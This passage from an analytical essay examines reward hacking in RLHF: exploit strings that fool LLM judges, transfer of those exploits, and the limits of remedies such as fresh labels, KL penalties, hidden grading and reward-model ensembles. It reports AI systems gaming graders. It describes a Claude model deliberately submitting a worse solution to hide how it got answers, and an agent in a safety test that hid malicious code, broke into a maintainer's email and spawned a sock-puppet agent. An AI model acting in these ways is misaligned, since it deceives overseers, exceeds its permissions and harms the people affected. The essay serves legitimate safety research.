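which is 1.9 for a rate of 20 percent and 0.7 for 64 percent. These are close to the rates on the hard and easy problems. An accepted empty answer therefore pushed the policy about 2.6 times as hard where correct solutions were scarce. The AIME runs by Tiwari and colleagues, in which policies earned high rewards while solving almost nothing, fit the same pattern.

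Lyu and colleagues used one small policy and planted answers that other researchers had already identified. A larger policy might use reasoning to arrive at an exploit it had never produced before. Zhao and colleagues also saw collapse without planting, so policies must sometimes produce exploits often enough on their own for training to reinforce them.

### What best-of-n would find

In principle, best-of-n could separate exploits that existed before training from those that training built up. Zhang and colleagues found that 1.1 percent of the scrambled responses already outscored GPT-5's answer before training. As a rough estimate, if these successes were spread evenly over the prompts, best-of-62 would find one about half the time, so selection alone would have found the weakness. Training made the weakness far worse. Best-of-n would be unlikely to find responses scoring around 44, because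 the average score before training was −18.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n on the different task of finding loopholes in simulated regulations. It reports that reinforcement learning found more of the loopholes in historical regulations (61 against 54 percent) and in synthetic ones (52 against 44 percent), but fewer in fictional ones (52 against 61 percent). The test requires knowing whether the two methods found the same loopholes, which these totals don't show.

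### Transfer to other graders

Adversarial images often fool more than one network. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the openers from their collapsed run would also fool other judges. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems on which each judge accepted the opener as correct.

| Judge | "Solution" | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, used in the training run | 90.5 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
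| LLaMA3-70B | 82.2 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 40.1 | 21.1 | 53.6 |
| GPT-o1 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.4 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.9 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The openers transferred well to a large model from a different company and much less well to a smaller model from the same family. The policy had trained against only one of these judges, so the transfer must come from errors the judges share. An opponent with general knowledge of graders might also have chosen answers that work on many of them, but the example shows that answers can transfer widely without such an opponent.

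Zhao and colleagues trained a judge, Master-RM-7B, to resist the openers. They took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The fragments included none of the test strings, yet the new judge rejected nearly all of those strings and still agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did. Rejecting known strings is an easier test than withstanding a policy trained against the new judge. Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a 2025 study, *AdvJudge-Zero*, that did train a policy against a hardened judge, and the judge prevented the sudden rises in wrongly accepted answers.

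The adversarial examples that Adv-RM found transferred far less. Bukharin and colleagues report weak transfer for attacks on the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This is partly due to the method, whose objective rewards responses that the second reward model scores low. For two of the three targets, that second model was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which was also one of the targets. Even so, the different weaknesses are informative. The policy must have learned from the scores that one particular reward model favours answers without punctuation, since general knowledge about graders would hardly suggest it.

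Wang's own experiments fall in between. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K against judges that saw no reference answer. The exploits were fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic error. In one, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. The policies already made many such mistakes before training, and training shifted them towards mistakes the judge would accept. With the smaller policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 27 to 86 percent, while accuracy on new problems fell from 33 to 25 percent.

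To test transfer, Wang took wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted and gave them to a Llama judge that had played no part in the training. Wang then measured how much the Llama judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. Answers accepted by the weakest Qwen judge showed essentially no transfer, with a fraction of 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. For the two stronger Qwen judges, the fraction ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, although some of those "wrong" answers were correct ones that the scoring program had misread. One explanation is that a strong judge makes fewer errors unique to it, so other judges share a larger proportion of its errors.

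Adversarial outputs can also inflate a gold score that comes from another model, if they transfer to that model. Wang cites a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with a gold judge partly because they produced adversarial outputs.

### Rewording

If slightly rewording a response removes its undeserved high score, the response resembles the adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues described as lying in isolated pockets of the input space. If the score stays high, the grader is wrong more broadly about what makes an answer good.

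Zhao and colleagues tried the opener "Solution" in four languages, which is a simple version of this test. On GSM8K, the judge from the training run accepted the English word 90.5 percent of the time, the Chinese 89.4 percent, the Spanish 83.6 percent and the Japanese 77.2 percent. For GPT-4o the figures were 40.1, 25.0, 1.9 and 0.5 percent. The training-run judge therefore had a broad flaw, while GPT-4o's errors depended heavily on wording. Near-synonyms also changed GPT-4o's acceptance rate somewhat, from 21.1 percent for "Thought process:" to 16.1 percent for "mental process".

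The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found was more fragile, at least in a version of the attack that used a different code. They cut the responses short at various points and scored what was left. The average score was above 30 with all 2,048 tokens, but only about 7 with the first 1,792, well below GPT-5's average. Removing the last eighth of a meaningless string shouldn't change its quality, so the score depended on a very specific pattern.

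Wording can change a model's verdict even when no one is attacking the model. In robotics, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rephrasing the instruction flipped the success-or-failure verdicts of some general-purpose models on more than half of the recorded attempts.

Training can reduce this sensitivity. *reWordBench* (2025) describes reward models trained on pairs of paraphrases, with a loss that adds a penalty for scoring the two versions differently:

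(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

Here s is the desired score, y′ is a paraphrase of y, and α sets the strength of the penalty. These reward models also became more robust to other changes they had not been trained on. But the test used benchmark responses, and a policy trained against such a reward model might still find errors that remain after paraphrasing, such as a preference for flattery.

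The most informative test for RLHF would be to take high-scoring bad responses from an ordinary run, have people or another model paraphrase them, and score them again. A sharp drop in scores would suggest that training had found patterns of tokens that a policy could hardly have predicted from general knowledge of graders. Stable scores would be consistent with either a learned habit or a deliberate strategy. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the policy's beliefs about its grader.

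## How the label changes safety arguments and remedies

Most experiments don't yet show whether a policy's behavior is a learned habit or a deliberate strategy. Calling the policy an adversary doesn't establish that it will deceive its developers, and rejecting the label doesn't establish that its failures will stay predictable. People sometimes draw these conclusions anyway, which affects which safety measures look sufficient.

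### Two faulty inferences

One inference starts from a well-supported finding and ends by predicting deceit:

1. RLHF can train a policy to produce adversarial examples, meaning bad responses with high scores.
2. The policy is therefore an adversary. (The meaning shifts here, from something that produces a certain kind of output to an opponent with a goal.)
3. Adversaries hide what they are doing, so the policy will hide from oversight.

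Best-of-n sampling also finds adversarial examples, although it leaves the policy unchanged and involves no concealment. When a policy learned to answer "Solution" to every problem, anyone who read its outputs could see the exploit.

If a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, training will reinforce bad responses that the monitor misses, so the policy's outputs will come to evade the monitor without any intent to hide. This happens only with checks that influence training. Predicting that a policy will also evade checks it did not encounter in training requires evidence that it has a goal its overseers would object to and that it can tell when they are watching.

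The other inference runs in the opposite direction:

1. No adversary was present when Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in 2022, because their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model.
2. Overoptimization is therefore not adversarial. (The meaning shifts here, from a fact about particular policies to a property of the process, whatever policy it trains.)
3. The measured trends will therefore continue in later models.

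Gao and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and they list adversarial Goodhart as a subject for future experiments. Even without an agent, the trends could stop holding if a longer search reached responses on which the reward model fails in a new way. The paper's evidence comes from GPT-3-era models answering general instructions, plus similar-looking results in one other setting.

### A dispute about the cost of human data

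In its 2023 agenda, FAR AI counted even a simple training algorithm as a possible adversary. In response, another safety researcher accepted that policies exploit reward models but argued that this does not make ordinary RLHF dangerous as long as developers keep collecting human judgements during training.

On this account, new labels correct exploits. When the policy finds an exploit, responses that use it appear among those people compare, and people mark them down. The retrained reward model stops overrating those responses, and the policy moves on, perhaps to another exploit. The reward model only has to be accurate on average for what the current policy writes, and each batch of labels lets the policy move a little further. A weak reward model therefore costs money, because developers need labels more often. The objector expected this cost to fall, since larger models seemed to learn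 from fewer examples and companies have commercial reasons to reduce it. The argument holds only if the policy does not fool the people who give the labels.

A co-author of the agenda conceded much of this for ordinary RLHF with repeated labelling. At worst, the policy would jump from one exploit to the next and never become useful, which is probably not very dangerous. But the co-author thought RLHF could need far more labels than the objector expected. If people have to correct most exploits one by one, the number of labels could grow exponentially instead of linearly. In that case, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly. Deliberate adversarial training had left other models vulnerable, and the co-author saw no reason to expect the accidental version in RLHF to work better.

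The co-author made no such concession for tasks whose outputs people can't judge. If a policy submits a program too large for anyone to check, people may label an exploit as good work, and the next reward model will learn to reward it. Debate between AI systems and other kinds of scalable oversight are meant for these tasks, but they rely on helper models that a policy could also exploit. As a possible solution, the co-author suggested that a helper could learn to answer "I don't know" when people couldn't judge an input or when the input looked adversarial. The oversight procedure could then break the problem into easier parts. Nobody had solved the problem of detecting adversarial examples, but it might be easier than resisting them.

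They also disagreed about how exploits affect the policy. The co-author mainly worried that rewarding an exploit might strengthen a part of the network that works against the developers. When people later noticed and penalized the exploit, training might remove that part or might teach it to fool them better. The objector doubted that occasional rewards for exploits would much affect how a model behaves elsewhere. This question matters more for safety than the price of labels, because rewarding exploits might be how a search without goals produces an agent that has goals.

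Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, was another point of difference. The objector thought it should remove the problem, while the co-author suspected that it only makes the problem implicit. The mathematics gives the co-author some support. Solving the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty for the score gives

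proxy(y) = λ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + λ log Z,

so a policy trained in this way still implies a score for every response, and those scores can be wrong.

### What fresh labels add

Gao and colleagues offer a way to estimate the value of fresh labels. Their fitted curve for reinforcement learning is R = d(α − β log d), where R is the gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose that developers split a run of total length d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each round. Each round covers a distance of d/k, so the final gold score is

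k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + β · d · log k.

The last term is the gain from relabelling. With β = 0.1, d = 10 and k = 4, it is 0.1 × 10 × log 4, or about 1.4. Gao and colleagues scaled their gold scores to have a variance of 1, so this is about 1.4 standard deviations. Doubling the number of rounds again would add another 0.69.

The formula fits either side of the dispute about labeling cost, depending on how developers use the extra rounds. If the total distance stays at 10, a gain of G takes e^G rounds, so the number of labels grows exponentially with the gain. But if developers keep the length of each round fixed and use more rounds to train further, each round raises the gold score by the same amount, so the number of labels grows linearly with the gain, as the objector's argument requires. With α = 0.5 and rounds of length 2.5, for example, each round adds 1.02.

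Both calculations assume that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances from each round can be added together. Gao and colleagues made these assumptions for simplicity and had not tested them. The co-author's concern is a reason to doubt that α and β stay constant, because labels from people who can't judge the outputs would produce worse reward models in later rounds. The formula also can't hold for very short rounds. The fitted curve is infinitely steep at zero, so the formula would imply an unlimited gain from splitting a run finely enough. Fresh labels also don't change the α term, which Gao and colleagues link to ordinary noise in the reward model.

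An agent that behaves well until testing ends would defeat the method even if every label were correct. It would give good responses in each round and people would rate them accurately, so the ratings would give the new reward model no information about what the agent planned to do later. The measured gold scores could follow the formula exactly, but β describes only errors that appear in the policy's outputs during training, and the formula has no term for a change of behaviour afterwards.

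Suppose developers think there is a 5 percent chance that a policy is seriously flawed, and then see 1,000 test responses without a problem. If a flawed policy would show its flaw in 1 percent of responses, the chance that this one is flawed falls to about two in a million. But if a flawed policy would wait until after testing to show its flaw, the chance stays at 5 percent no matter how many test responses the developers check.

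Real policies may fall between these cases. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A policy without a hidden goal can do this simply because training has rewarded it for satisfying evaluators. With or without such a goal, its good behaviour under test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

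### Evidence since the 2023 exchange

The objector can point out that RLHF has not broken down as models have grown. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) described most language models of the time as "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Repairing a reward model can also take little effort, as Bukharin and colleagues found when they retrained theirs on the attacks from Adv-RM.

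OpenAI's GPT-4o update supports both sides. The company noticed that the model flattered users and withdrew the update within days, as the objector would expect of a business. But human feedback corrects a reward model only when people dislike the exploit. Part of the training signal for this update came from users' approval, so collecting more of the same ratings might have made the problem worse.

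Go programs still lost to newly trained attackers after nine rounds of attack and defence, which is evidence that the remedy would take a lot of work. The √log M law that Aouad and colleagues found for their smallest reward model also suggests that the number of comparisons needed, M, grows steeply. After the 40 percent rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, another 40 percent rise would take about 60 billion. However, Aouad and colleagues used a fixed set of comparisons, whereas the objector had in mind new labels on whatever the policy had just learned to write. Their result shows that labels collected in advance are a poor substitute for these new labels.

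The results are mixed on whether exploits change the policy more broadly. The co-author's worry is supported by the 2025 studies of models that learned to cheat openly, but not by OpenAI's o3 run, where successful cheating was rare. The amount of rewarded cheating may explain the difference. If so, the objector could be right about occasional exploits but wrong about a run in which they become common.

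Reinforcement learning is now also used for tasks that programs grade, such as coding. People don't compare pairs of responses in this kind of training, so they don't routinely get a chance to rate an exploit poorly. Someone has to notice the exploit and fix the grader. The co-author had predicted a version of this problem, in which developers who wanted abilities beyond the starting model's would need far more reinforcement learning than human labels could cover.

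### What each remedy assumes

Developers have several ways to limit overoptimization, and each depends on a different assumption about the reward model or the policy.

| Remedy | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| More comparisons | The policy's new responses resemble those that people compared | The search moves into unfamiliar territory |
| KL penalty or early stopping | The starting policy is sound and rarely writes exploits | The starting policy is already flawed, or bad behaviour is confined to rare prompts |
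| Fresh human labels each round | Exploits appear during training and people recognize them | People can't judge the outputs, or the policy waits |
| Adversarial training | Future exploits resemble those already found | Training finds a new variation |
| Several reward models | The models make different errors | They share a blind spot |
| Hidden grading | The policy can't infer the hidden part, and developers don't select on it | The policy guesses well, or developers retrain until it passes |

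Adding comparisons is the most conventional remedy. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that models of all sizes improved with more. Four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same data four times didn't change it. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss (their error on comparisons held out from training) are equally robust to optimization. But validation loss can't predict robustness in general, because retraining against Adv-RM improved robustness while hardly changing the benchmark score.

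In the 2022 experiment, the KL penalty had little more effect than early stopping, and it left a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than in runs without a penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on update size seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did.

Staying close to the starting policy helps only if that policy is good. If the starting policy already had a bad goal, the penalty would help preserve that goal. The penalty can also miss rare behaviour, because it averages over prompts. Suppose a policy always gives a harmful response on one prompt in 10,000, and the starting policy gave that response a probability of e^−20, or about two in a billion. The KL divergence on that prompt is 20 nats, but this adds only 0.002 nats to the average over all prompts. An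 agent waiting for a particular opportunity would behave this way, while a policy without goals would seldom learn such a pattern by accident.

Using several reward models works best when their errors are independent. Suppose each of three models overrates one bad response in ten, and developers use the lowest of the three scores. If the errors are independent, all three models will overrate only one bad response in 1,000. If half of each model's errors are shared by all three, they will all overrate about one in 20, and training will then favour those responses. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility of "substantial correlation between RMs" as a limitation of their own experiment, in which one reward model judged the others. Tests of whether attacks transfer between graders have had mixed results: the word "Solution" fooled many judges, but Adv-RM's attacks transferred little.

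Hidden grading depends most on whether the policy can reason about its grader. If a check never affects training, training puts no pressure on the policy to beat it. A policy that knows about graders in general might still guess what the check looks for, but it would have to succeed without trial and error. In its agenda, FAR AI calls this exploit difficult but warns against relying on secrecy, since people have often attacked systems whose workings they couldn't see.

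Hidden checks also become less reliable if developers retrain until a model passes. If each flawed version has a 10 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65 percent. FAR AI compares this to researchers overfitting to a test set. Tools that examine a policy's weights are harder to evade because a policy has only indirect control over its own weights, but repeated retraining can still select for flawed models that these tools miss.

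The remedies complement one another against a search without goals, because an exploit that gets past one is likely to appear in the policy's outputs, where another can catch it. But most of them fail together against an agent that waits until training ends to misbehave, because they depend on what the policy does during training. Developers who are unsure which case they face therefore can't treat the six remedies as independent layers of protection.

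### Whether alignment resembles computer security

Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends that AI alignment researchers adopt a "security mindset", assuming that something will find and exploit any flaw in a design. In 2023 another alignment researcher argued that this is the wrong approach to training an AI system to have good values, because nothing in the training process is trying to defeat the developers.

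The argument rests on a contrast between attackers and training algorithms. A security product that blocks 99 percent of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers study it and find ways around it. An alignment method that produces a well-behaved system 99 percent of the time is close to a full solution, because gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat the method. Users do attack chatbots with hostile prompts, but the researcher pointed out that ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards prompts that would make it break its own rules.

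The same researcher denied that good values require perfect robustness. Torture or starvation could drive almost anyone to act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. Having good values depends on whether a person or an AI system tends to avoid situations that would corrupt its behaviour. The researcher accepted that a serious enough failure would create a hostile intelligence, but argued that the remedy is to avoid creating one, since defending against every possible opponent is probably impossible.

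For RLHF, the 99 percent argument is sound when applied to complete training methods but misleading when applied to reward models. In the toy case with three responses, one rare error was enough to spoil the trained policy, because the update rule concentrated on that error without any strategic reasoning. The researcher advised against rewarding AI systems for bad actions, but admitted that this is hard when developers don't know exactly what a learned reward function rewards. Others call training adversarial because of this same difficulty.

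One respondent to the critique accepted that training algorithms don't think about their developers but argued that the networks they produce might. Security differs from ordinary engineering because the system can respond to the designer's plans. If a training method works only because the policy isn't reasoning about it, developers need to know whether it will still work once the policy can. The respondent also thought most combinations of training objective and data would lead to misaligned systems, so developers need the security mindset before training, when they choose what to optimize. The optimist expected pretrained models to fill the gaps in an objective sensibly, as language models increasingly do with vague instructions.

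Others defend the comparison with security without assuming an opponent. A program can contain a dozen flaws that are each harmless until an attacker combines them. A powerful search for high scores can also reach combinations that no designer imagined, even if it has no goal. On this view, the security mindset is meant to keep adversaries from arising. Optimists have a similar aim, and the two sides disagree about how difficult it will be to achieve.

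Critics of this version expect people to survive early failures and learn from them. They also expect AI systems that have learned common sense to avoid extreme plans. Later evidence has weakened one part of the optimistic case. In 2023 it was reasonable to say that chatbots weren't working around their developers' safeguards, but a version of Claude Mythos has since submitted a deliberately worse solution so that nobody would suspect how it had obtained the answers. Such episodes show that a model can take its overseers into account, though not that most training produces opponents.

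Researchers still disagree about how difficult alignment is. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate in which Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman AI is probably beyond current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, who works on scalable oversight, indicated strong disagreement.

### Christiano's argument in November 2026

Christiano, who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three public lectures in Toronto that month in a series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals are in charge and people can no longer stop them.

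Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the two speakers described RLHF as a temporary fix because it rewards a high score instead of real help. They also warned that AI systems are learning to game the grading. Hinton added that producing answers people like is different from having the goals those people intended.

Christiano's example was a safety test of a Claude agent by the UK AI Security Institute. As Field recounts it, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it tried to hide what it had done. It also broke into a maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable.

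The parts of this argument need different senses of "adversary":

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Training rewards scores instead of help | The score differs from the goal; no adversary is needed |
| AI systems learn to game their grading | A search for high scores is enough |
| AI systems notice tests and adjust to them | The policy has a model of its grader |
| AI systems take over and people can't stop them | An agent pursues goals that conflict with people's |

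The conclusion requires an adversary in roughly Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, an agent whose goals differ from those of the people who rely on it. The agent doesn't have to hate anyone or have planned a takeover from the start. But a search that finds flaws in a reward model isn't enough, because nothing in such a search would resist being switched off. Arguing directly from reward hacking to takeover would repeat the faulty inference from adversarial examples to deceit. The argument still needs evidence that training on imperfect scores produces agents with goals of their own.

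The GitHub incident is part of that evidence. A habit of writing high-scoring text doesn't easily explain why the agent adapted its plan to particular people, deceived them and treated them as obstacles. It was an adversary of the maintainers by any of the definitions that require a goal. But its goal seems to have been to complete the challenge that the testers had set, so the incident doesn't show that it had a hidden aim or was working against its reward model. Christiano's definition of takeover doesn't require a hidden aim. An AI system could meet it by pursuing an assigned task hard enough, if people stood in the way.

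The choice of remedy also depends on which sense of "adversary" applies. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes an interview in which Christiano expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Gibbs reports that, in the lectures, Christiano proposed that developers stop training larger models until they have a reliable way to slow down later. Better graders would be the natural priority if the only danger were a search that exploits grading errors. The case for slowing down depends much more on the possibility that training will produce agents that behave well only while someone is checking.
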